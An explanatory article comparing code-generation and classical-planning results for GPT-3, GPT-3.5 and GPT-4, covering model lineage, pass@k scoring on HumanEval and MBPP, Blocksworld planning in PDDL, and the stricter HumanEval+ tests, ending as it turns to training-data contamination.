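# Planning and code generation in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: what was new, and how far it generalised

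## Which models and which skills are in question?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. Users and researchers soon credited them with two skills that earlier language models seemed to lack: writing a working program from a description in English, and laying out a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. Whether those skills were new depends on which earlier models they are compared with and what counts as a program or a plan.

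A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights inside its network, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large collection of documents. It has no separate part for programming or planning. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the same prompt can produce different answers because the choice of each token is usually partly random.

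### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of the company's old and new models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The paper tested whether a model could pick up a task from the prompt alone, with no further training. A zero-shot prompt holds only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt holds as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. Researchers often call the full-sized GPT-3 davinci, its name in OpenAI's programming interface.

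OpenAI then developed davinci in two directions, according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which traced the models through OpenAI's own documentation. One direction was training it to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user wants. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts and rank the models' outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on the written answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward in a final round of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The resulting InstructGPT models kept GPT-3's architecture, but the contractors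 preferred the largest one's output to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

Other work focused on code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The result, Codex, could write short working functions a year before any model was called GPT-3.5. A production version of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

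In 2022 OpenAI released code-davinci-002, a model it had trained on a mix of ordinary text and billions of lines of source code. OpenAI built the later GPT-3.5 models on top of this model.

| Model | Starting point | What OpenAI added | Series, by OpenAI's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | next-token training on general text | GPT-3 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | fine-tuning on human-written answers and top-rated model answers | GPT-3 |
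| Codex (2021) | GPT-3 family | training on Python code | neither; it precedes GPT-3.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3 | training on text and code | GPT-3.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | fine-tuning of the same kind as for text-davinci-001 | GPT-3.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF | GPT-3.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | optimisation for chat | GPT-3.5 |
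| GPT-4 | undisclosed | next-token training, then RLHF | GPT-4 |

The phrase "earlier models" is therefore ambiguous. Compared with davinci, which OpenAI never set out to train for programming, gpt-3.5-turbo is a large improvement, having been trained on a great deal of code. Compared with the Codex of 2021, it looks like an improvement on something that already worked. Ye and colleagues describe code-davinci-002 as both the most capable Codex model and the base of the GPT-3.5 series, so a comparison of "Codex" with "GPT-3.5" may compare a model with itself. No one outside OpenAI can say exactly what changed between the two series, because the company's documentation did not specify how their training differed.

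The names have confused specialists too. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, list text-davinci-002 as "Instruct-GPT3", although OpenAI counts it as GPT-3.5. A reader who relies on their column headings will attribute a later model's plans to GPT-3. "GPT-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" also cover several dated versions. Zheng and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4 alone, from March, June and November 2023. OpenAI set January 4, 2024 as the date for withdrawing davinci and the three text-davinci models, so researchers can no longer rerun the old experiments through its public interface. They can't use the model now offered as davinci-002 to do so either, because it is a different model. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page presents it as a replacement for the original and gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, more than a year after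 GPT-3 appeared.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design used throughout the GPT line. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token on public data and data licensed from other companies, and then applied RLHF. Citing competition and safety, the company withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, how it built the dataset and the details of the training method. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a gain over GPT-3.5 came from a larger model, better data or a new technique. They also cannot search the training data for test problems, and have to rely on OpenAI's own checks. Those checks found that portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in the training data, and OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results.

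Two results suggest that the models' knowledge came from training before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and that RLHF mainly changed how they responded. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF, and Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, was no better than text-davinci-002 on most of their language tasks. But neither experiment measured programming or planning.

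### Code generation and its scoring

In most experiments on these models, code generation means writing one self-contained function. The prompt gives the function's name and inputs, followed by a docstring, a short English description that often includes examples. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 such problems by hand and called the set HumanEval. They avoided existing exercises because GitHub, the source of their training data, already contained solutions to many of them.

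Chen and colleagues scored each answer by running it. Each problem comes with an average of 7.7 unit tests, each of which gives the function an input and compares the output with the correct one. Older evaluations measured how closely a program's text resembled a reference solution. That works badly for code because programs that look different can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

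In this literature, a program is "correct" if it passes the tests, so the label is only as reliable as the tests. One HumanEval problem, for example, asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. A program that adds up everything in the even positions without checking for oddness also returns 12. On a list of five threes it returns 9, which is again right. Its mistake shows only on the third example in the docstring, the list 30, 13, 24, 321, where it returns 54 instead of 0.

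Because a model's answers vary, a single attempt per problem gives a noisy score. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, the experimenter draws a larger number n of programs for a problem and counts the number c that pass. Imagine choosing k of the n programs at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do so, where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k that one can form from n things. In C(n−c, k) of those ways every chosen program is a failure. Hence

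pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all the problems in the set.

If 3 of 10 sampled programs are correct (n = 10, c = 3), the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1, which is the plain success rate. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups, 21 of which contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. From k = 8 upwards the value is exactly 1, because there are only seven failures. Calculating pass@5 directly from the success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives values that are too low on average. For their own estimates they drew 200 programs per problem, with k up to 100.

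The choice of k changes what the score means. Pass@1 corresponds to a user who asks once and uses whatever program the model returns. Pass@100 corresponds to a user who can try a hundred programs and has a perfect set of tests for picking a correct one, which few users have. The two figures together are more informative than either alone. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both, whereas a model that solves every problem in half of its attempts has a pass@1 of 50% but a pass@100 of practically 100%.

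### Classical planning

Valmeekam and colleagues tested models on classical planning, in which the starting state is fully known, the effect of every action is certain, and a program can check the answer. They object to testing models on everyday plans, such as a wedding schedule or a week of menus, because nobody carries them out and readers tend to give a plausible one the benefit of the doubt.

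A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal, and a domain that describes the possible facts and actions. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The next state is the current one with those changes made. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal.

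The best-known example is Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it holds, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from the one beneath. A block is "clear" if nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. Suppose that block C sits on block A, that A and B stand on the table, and that the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

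| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand empty | hand holds C; A and B clear on the table |
| 2 | put down C | hand holds C | A, B and C clear on the table; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up B | B is clear and on the table, hand empty | hand holds B; A and C clear on the table |
| 4 | stack B on C | hand holds B, C is clear | B on C; A on the table; hand empty |
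| 5 | pick up A | A is clear and on the table, hand empty | hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | stack A on B | hand holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C: goal met |

A plan can fail because one of its actions is not allowed, or because its actions are all allowed but do not reach the goal. A plan that starts with "pick up A" fails immediately because C is on top of A. A plan that unstacks C from A, puts down C, picks up A and stacks A on B uses only allowed actions, but it achieves only half of the goal. B is still not on C, and the hand cannot lift B while A is on it, so the planner must take A off B again. Planning therefore requires more than listing sensible steps, because achieving one part of the goal can interfere with another. Valmeekam and colleagues deliberately varied this interference in their test problems, which had three to five blocks.

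Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. A domain file defines the actions, and a separate problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the stacking action and the three-block problem look like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
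  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (clear ?y)) (not (holding ?x))))

(:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
       (clear C) (clear B) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

The question marks stand for blocks yet to be named, and "not" marks the facts that the action makes false. A planning program doesn't use the meanings of the words, so replacing "stack" and "clear" with nonsense words throughout would leave the solutions the same.

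A plan validator, usually VAL, does mechanically what the table above does by hand. Howey and Long (2003) explain in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that VAL became possible once the planning competition had fixed an exact meaning for its version of the language, and therefore for "valid plan". Valmeekam and colleagues cite a later paper, *VAL*, by Howey, Long and Fox (2004). In their experiments, the feedback on an invalid plan gives either the step that failed and its unmet precondition, or the unmet parts of the goal.

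Language models usually answer in English, so Valmeekam and colleagues used fixed templates to turn each answer into PDDL before passing it to VAL. If their program could not extract a plan from an answer, they marked it wrong. They did not penalise plans for unnecessary steps. In one problem, GPT-4 needlessly moved a second block out of the way and took six steps when four would have been enough, but they still counted the plan as a success.

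### What "absent in earlier models" can mean

Even before GPT-4, people described skills as absent from earlier models. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, said that GPT-3's ability to perform tasks from few or no examples was "mostly absent" in the much smaller GPT-2. Yet Brown and colleagues cite GPT-2 scores of 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and 55 points out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. The skill was weak and uneven, so "absent" was imprecise. When people use the word about programming and planning, they can mean any of three things.

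A skill can be called new when earlier models scored near zero on tests of it. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, but Chen and colleagues also report that it could write simple programs from docstrings, which partly encouraged them to build Codex. These findings are compatible because a score of zero describes a model's performance on one set of problems, at one level of difficulty, when prompted in one way.

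It can also mean a success rate too low to be useful. Chen and colleagues describe a string-unscrambling problem that the largest Codex model had a 0.5% chance of solving on each attempt. A user who asks once will almost never get a correct program, but 100 attempts have about a 39% chance of producing at least one, which a set of tests could identify. Rates this low are also easy to mistake for zero, since a run of 200 attempts would contain no successes about 37% of the time. When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results from smaller models, it noted that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, and left out the 15 hardest problems.

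In the strongest sense, a model lacks a skill if it cannot solve a certain kind of problem however it is prompted and however often it is sampled. Very little evidence establishes that a model lacks a skill in this sense. The most relevant result is from OpenAI's smaller GPT models without training on code, which stayed near 0% on HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem (pass@100). This result still does not rule out occasional success, since 200 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

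A model can also fail because of how it was prompted, so a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that it lacks a skill. Ye and colleagues found that davinci handled many language tasks when the prompt ended with the word "Answer". When they deleted that word, it gave far fewer usable answers, or none, on most of the datasets they tried. On some tasks, davinci produced nothing usable from an instruction alone but gave results when the prompt included three worked examples. They tested it on only 100 items per dataset, but the effect was large. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could also answer questions about code, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT did.

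The planning experiments have the same limit. Valmeekam and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and took a single plan for each problem. They tried davinci with one style of prompt, and it produced valid plans for six of 600 Blocksworld problems, a 1% success rate that is too low to be useful. Before OpenAI scheduled davinci for withdrawal, nobody measured how it would do with a hundred varied attempts at each problem.

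## How much better did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short programs?

The first HumanEval scores date from 2021, when OpenAI built the benchmark to measure Codex. Chen and colleagues compare some of its 164 problems to simple software interview questions, but the easiest are simpler still, such as writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The 12-billion-parameter Codex wrote that function correctly in about 90% of attempts, but succeeded in only 17% when asked for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions. Each attempt ended when the model began something new, such as a second function. Because a model's programs can be faulty or harmful, the researchers ran them in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer.

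With one sample per problem, GPT-3 solved 0%, GPT-J solved 11.4% and Codex solved 28.8%. Codex reached 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each problem and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The 0% in the paper's chart is for a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, but the full-sized GPT-3, davinci, later scored 0.0% as well.

By 2021, GPT-J could already solve about one HumanEval problem in nine, which matters for any claim that GPT-3.5 brought something new. The largest free model from Tabnine, a leading code-completion product, solved 2.6% of the problems. GPT-J was an openly available, general-purpose model with 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's size, and 8% of its training text was code from GitHub.

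Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Codex further on standalone functions that worked correctly. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100. Most of the gain from taking 100 samples depends on having tests to identify a correct program. When they instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of how much probability the model assigned to its own text, the program was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

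### All the models under the same settings

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because prompts and sampling settings vary. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran OpenAI's models themselves, from davinci to GPT-4, with the same settings. On HumanEval, they gave each model the instruction "Complete the code:" followed by the problem, with no worked example, and sampled 100 programs at a temperature of 0.8.

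They also used MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), which Google researchers published in 2021. It contains about a thousand short tasks for beginners, each with a brief description in English and tests that the program must pass. The prompt for MBPP included three worked examples.

The table gives their results in percent. The last two names end with the month and day of the version. Zheng and colleagues identify code-cushman-001 as the 12-billion-parameter Codex. They gave no pass@100 figures for the two GPT-3 models.

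| Model | Series | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | 0.0 | – | 4.6 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | 0.6 | – | 11.9 |
| code-cushman-001 | Codex | 21.2 | 79.3 | 50.2 |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 91.5 | 67.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | 29.3 | 89.0 | 70.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | 57.6 | 89.6 | 77.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | GPT-3.5 | 53.9 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
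| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 | 66.3 | 82.9 | 85.5 |

Even davinci could write some correct programs. Given three examples to imitate, it succeeded in about one in 22 attempts on MBPP, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' remark that GPT-3 could write simple programs.

HumanEval scores vary widely among the GPT-3.5 models. The first, code-davinci-002, scored only three points higher than the 2021 Codex. The largest rise within the series was 28.3 points, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. GPT-4 scored 12.4 points higher than gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a difference of about 20 of the 164 problems. Whether it is true that GPT-4 doubled GPT-3.5's score, or barely improved on it, therefore depends on which GPT-3.5 model is being compared.

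Some of these differences depend on the temperature. Zheng and colleagues found that high temperatures lower pass@1, especially for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. At temperature 0, code-davinci-002's score rose from 24.2 to 30.3 and text-davinci-003's from 57.6 to 60.1, so the later model still scored about twice as high. The score of the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, rose to 61.4, slightly above text-davinci-003's, so the apparent decline between those two models disappeared.

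With 100 attempts per problem, the models' scores were much closer. The 2021 Codex scored 79.3, about the same as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and less than four points below GPT-4, while code-davinci-002 scored highest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and RLHF helped models solve at the first attempt problems they had previously solved only occasionally, but slightly reduced the number they could solve at all. If so, GPT-4 outscored Codex on HumanEval mostly because it was more reliable.

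The lower pass@100 scores of gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 may reflect more repetitive answers rather than a loss of skill, because pass@100 also depends on how varied the samples are. A model that writes nearly the same program 100 times gains little from the extra attempts. The pass@100 of text-davinci-003 was only 61.6 at temperature 0, where its samples were almost identical, but 92.7 at temperature 1. The improvement in pass@1, from 21.2 to 66.3, was large.

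### The June 2023 scores

OpenAI updated both chat models during 2023, and one of the updates upsets the order of the generations. Zheng and colleagues measured these pass@1 scores:

| Version | gpt-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | gpt-3.5-turbo, MBPP | GPT-4, HumanEval | GPT-4, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 53.9 | 82.3 | 66.3 | 85.5 |
| June 2023 | 80.0 | 98.0 | 66.4 | 85.7 |
| November 2023 | 61.4 | 78.5 | 84.6 | 86.3 |

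In June gpt-3.5-turbo, the cheaper, older model, was ahead of GPT-4 by almost 14 points on HumanEval and 12 on MBPP. Zheng and colleagues call the scores "striking" and treat them as a real improvement in coding. They relate the scores to what they call the seesaw phenomenon, in which an update improves some abilities and worsens others. The same update lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, from 33.4 to 20.4. They also note that OpenAI warned that a new version might do worse on some tasks. They don't explain the gain in coding.

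The 98.0 that gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 scored on MBPP is hard to accept as a measure of programming skill. With a single attempt, it did better than GPT-4 (95.3) and code-davinci-002 (97.5) did with 80. By November the next version's score had fallen back to 78.5. Training on the benchmark's problems, or on close copies of them, could produce such a peak, as could a fault in the scoring. Zheng and colleagues investigated neither possibility.

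GPT-4's rise to 84.6 on HumanEval has better support, because the GPT-4 that served ChatGPT users in September 2023 scored 84.8 in a separate test. The November model was an early release of GPT-4 Turbo, an upgraded model, and its MBPP score hardly changed. The March versions are better for comparing the generations as OpenAI first released them.

### OpenAI's results on harder problems

OpenAI reported HumanEval scores of 67.0% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for GPT-3.5, although about a quarter of the problems overlapped with GPT-4's training data. The GPT-4 score is close to the 66.3% that Zheng and colleagues obtained. The GPT-3.5 score is harder to compare with other results because OpenAI did not name the version.

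OpenAI also listed the best earlier result, 65.8%, which came from CodeT. CodeT has GPT-3.5 write many programs and its own tests, then uses the tests to choose among the programs. With this selection step, GPT-3.5 scored only 1.2 points below a single attempt by GPT-4. This suggests that GPT-3.5 could already produce most of the correct programs, but not reliably on the first attempt.

The two models differed more on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews and contests. Its problems usually require finding a suitable algorithm, and the site checks each answer against many test cases.

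| LeetCode difficulty | Problems | Solved by GPT-3.5 | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41 | 12 (29%) | 31 (76%) |
| Medium | 80 | 8 (10%) | 21 (26%) |
| Hard | 45 | 0 (0%) | 3 (7%) |
| All | 166 | 20 (12%) | 55 (33%) |

GPT-4 solved nearly three times as many problems as GPT-3.5, but more than half of those it solved were easy. It failed about three-quarters of the medium problems and almost all the hard ones. Someone who knew only that it had solved two-thirds of the HumanEval problems would have expected a much better result.

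The weakest result came from Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. It gives contestants an Elo rating, which rises when they do better against their rivals than their current rating predicts. OpenAI estimated a rating of 392 for GPT-4 and 260 for GPT-3.5, both below the 5th percentile of human contestants.

OpenAI calculated these figures by giving each model ten recent contests of about six problems, with ten attempts per problem. It simulated each contest 100 times and adjusted the rating repeatedly until it settled. The model solved nothing in roughly half of the simulations, and the published averages count each of those as a rating of zero. GPT-3.5 reached about 1000 in its best single contest, and GPT-4 reached about 1300. Because the averages include so many zeros, the 132-point gap between them is a poor measure of how far GPT-4 had advanced.

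### GPT-4 against human programmers

A later comparison put GPT-4 far higher among human contestants. Hou and Ji (2024), in *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, tested seven language models on past contests from LeetCode and the similar site GeeksforGeeks. They calculated where each model would have ranked under the contest rules, which consider problems solved, number of attempts and time spent. They ranked the models only on contests held after September 2021, which they took as the end of GPT-4's training data, because GPT-4 had solved every earlier LeetCode problem and did much worse on later ones.

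GPT-4 finished above the 85th percentile in 21 of 26 contests and above the 90th in 18. In three contests with more than 18,000 participants, it placed in the top 100. Most of the other six models, which included GPT-3.5, ranked near the 60th percentile.

GPT-4 beat 85% of contestants on one site and fewer than 5% on another, partly because it had more help on the first. Hou and Ji allowed it five attempts and passed on the site's error message after each failure, and GPT-4 could run its code on test cases before submitting it. With this help it solved all the easy LeetCode problems, 86% of the medium ones and about a third of the hard ones. When they only repeated the question up to five times, it solved 86%, 58% and 15%. The other models could not run their code before submitting it, so the rankings exaggerate GPT-4's lead, although it also beat them when all received the same kind of feedback.

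The human opponents differed too. More than 40% of the contestants in Hou and Ji's sample failed even the easiest problem, so a high percentile in these contests does not require expert skill. GPT-4 solved over 90% of the problems that at least a fifth of the contestants could solve. It solved only 33% of those that fewer than a tenth could solve, which left it well short of the best people on difficult problems.

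Everyday programming requests usually lack the exact statements and ready-made tests that come with contest problems. In *AI-Assisted Coding*, Poldrack, Lu and Beguš (2023) tested GPT-4 on 32 data-science tasks of the kind a researcher might want done, such as downloading article abstracts and sorting them by topic. The first answer worked for 12 tasks. Follow-up prompts led to working code for another 11, and the researchers gave up on the remaining nine after about five minutes on each.

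When Poldrack and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a hurdle model, a statistical model for counts with many zeros, it wrote a program that used a mistaken method also found in examples on GitHub. The program fitted the test data nearly as well as a correct version did, so only someone who knew hurdle models would have noticed the error. The results show how useful GPT-4 was, but not how much it had improved, because Poldrack and colleagues tested no earlier language model.

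### Which step was larger?

For short, simple functions, the improvement from GPT-3 to gpt-3.5-turbo was much larger than the improvement from gpt-3.5-turbo to GPT-4. For LeetCode problems, GPT-4 brought the larger improvement. OpenAI gave no LeetCode score for GPT-3, but GPT-3.5 solved only 12% of the problems, so it cannot have gained more than 12 percentage points over GPT-3. GPT-4 gained another 21 points.

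| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain, GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | Gain, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.0 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 53.9 | 12.4 |
| MBPP (Zheng and colleagues) | 4.6 | 82.3 | 85.5 | 77.7 | 3.2 |
| LeetCode (OpenAI) | not tested | 12.0 | 33.1 | at most 12.0 | 21.1 |

The earlier step shows the larger gain on the easy tests partly because GPT-3.5 had already solved so many of the problems. GPT-4 had fewer than 18 points left to gain on MBPP. It had more room to improve on HumanEval, where gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 still failed 46% of the time, but it reduced that failure rate by only about a quarter.

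The table uses gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 as GPT-3.5 for HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, this choice affects whether the step to GPT-3.5 or the step to GPT-4 is larger. The step to GPT-3.5 is larger with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 or text-davinci-003. The step to GPT-4 is larger with code-davinci-002 or text-davinci-002, and with the latter the gains are 29.3 points and then 37.0. On MBPP, the step to GPT-3.5 is larger with any of these four models.

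Two other changes to the comparison alter the size of the gains on HumanEval, but the first gain remains larger than the second. Starting from the 2021 Codex instead of davinci, while keeping gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, shrinks the first gain from 53.9 to 32.7 points, still well above the second gain of 12.4. Using the November 2023 versions of both chat models increases the second gain to 23.2 points.

The common impression that programming ability arrived with GPT-3.5 is right for simple functions when the model is compared with GPT-3, but much less so when it is compared with Codex. GPT-4 improved most clearly on problems that require an algorithm, raising the success rate from one in eight to one in three.

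### HumanEval and programming contests since 2023

GPT-4 soon lost its lead on short functions. Zheng, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected published results in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* and found that the best specialised models had overtaken it in code generation by January 2024. Their example is CodeFuse-CodeLlama-34B, which has 34 billion parameters. By 2025, leading general-purpose models solved more than 90% of HumanEval at the first attempt. Each failed at most 16 problems, too few to rank the models, so in 2026 HumanEval is mainly useful for comparing older or very small models.

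Competitive programming remained a useful test for longer, but in August 2026 an AI system outscored every human contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students. According to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026), nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and regions took part, and the winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Ginsburg reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) that NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the same problems. The threshold for a gold medal was 361.12. The system worked during the contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, so it could not have learned the solutions in training.

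This specialised system used a large language model trained on worked solutions to contest problems, drawn from a collection of 22,000. Its developers also created a procedure called GenCorrect, which generates varied programs, evaluates them and uses the results to write better ones. Ginsburg reports the effect of each on a smaller model tested on the 2025 olympiad. The model scored 130 points before the extra training and 291 after it, and GenCorrect raised the score to 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. More than half of the improvement came from repeated attempts and feedback, which had also raised the scores of Codex and GPT-4.

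## How much of the coding gain survives stricter tests and unseen problems?

A HumanEval score can overstate a model's skill because the tests may accept a wrong program, or because the model may have been trained on the problem and its solution. Adding tests exposes wrong programs, but detecting memorised solutions requires new problems.

### More tests for the same problems

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus, a program that adds tests to an existing benchmark. Each HumanEval problem comes with a reference solution, a program that people wrote to solve it, so EvalPlus can get the correct output by running that solution and only has to invent inputs. It works in three steps:

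1. **Seeds.** EvalPlus sends ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, with a request for new ones that would expose mistakes. Three such prompts yield about 30 inputs per problem. ChatGPT can meet conditions that random generation rarely satisfies, such as a rule that the input must be a palindrome.
2. **Type-aware mutation.** Getting thousands of inputs from ChatGPT would be slow and expensive, so a conventional program alters the seeds according to their data type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, removes or repeats part of a string, or changes one item in a list. The altered inputs join the pool and can change again, until there are about 1,000 for each problem.
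3. **Comparison.** EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input. If the outputs differ, the model's program fails.

Some inputs would be unfair, such as a negative number where the problem assumes a positive one. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discards inputs that break them.

The new benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues count an average of 9.6 in the original HumanEval, compared with the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues reported. But four very easy problems in the original have more than 100 tests each, and without them the average is 7.3.

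In one example, the original tests missed an error in a function ChatGPT wrote. The function was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. It finds the common elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the result to a set, which can undo the sorting because Python sets don't keep their elements in sorted order.

| Input lists | Correct answer | ChatGPT's answer | Benchmark |
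|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | HumanEval |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | HumanEval |
| 6, 8, 1 and 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 | HumanEval+ |

The function passes the original tests by luck. Python orders a set this small by each number's remainder when divided by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 stay in order, but 8 has remainder 0, so it comes first.

Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference solution for checking dates lacked a pair of brackets, so it rejected 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them to judge the models.

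The table shows some of their results as percentages. CodeGen-16B, an open model from 2022, scores close to the 2021 Codex on HumanEval. The two CodeLlama models are open 34-billion-parameter models from 2023. For pass@1, each model wrote one program per problem, without random sampling. GPT-4 has no pass@100 score because of the cost.

| Model | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval+, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | HumanEval+, pass@100 |
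|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 94.0 | 91.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9 | 26.8 | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-J | 12.2 | 10.4 | 31.8 | 25.9 |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that had passed HumanEval failed the stricter tests. The proportion was about the same for ChatGPT and GPT-J and slightly higher for CodeGen-16B. The weak original tests had therefore inflated the scores of old and new models to a similar degree. GPT-4, ChatGPT, CodeGen-16B and GPT-J stayed in the same order, but both CodeLlama models, which had scored close to ChatGPT, moved ahead of it.

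Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-3 or Codex. But davinci had scored 0.0 on these problems, and extra tests can hardly raise a score, so ChatGPT's lead over davinci cannot have shrunk by much more than the ten points ChatGPT lost.

The newer models may have gained more in the range of problems they can solve than the original pass@100 scores suggest. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the 2021 Codex solved about as many HumanEval problems in 100 attempts as gpt-3.5-turbo did (79.3% and 78.7%), which suggested that the newer model was mainly more reliable. Liu and colleagues got a much higher score for ChatGPT on the original tests, 94.0%, so the tie may depend on the model version and the sampling. The stricter tests cast further doubt on it, because they lowered CodeGen-16B's pass@100 score by ten points and ChatGPT's by only three. In 100 attempts, a weaker model has many chances to produce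 a wrong program that passes a few easy tests, and some of Codex's successes were probably of this kind.

The choice of tests matters more than the number of tests. Liu and colleagues also selected a small set of about 16 tests per problem, favouring inputs that had already exposed errors in other models' programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0 on this set, close to its 76.2 on the full set.

### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

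HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, so its scores can't show whether a model solved the problems or remembered the solutions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways test problems get into training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the solutions. Question-and-answer datasets used for fine-tuning may include similar items, and a developer may deliberately add test problems to raise a score.

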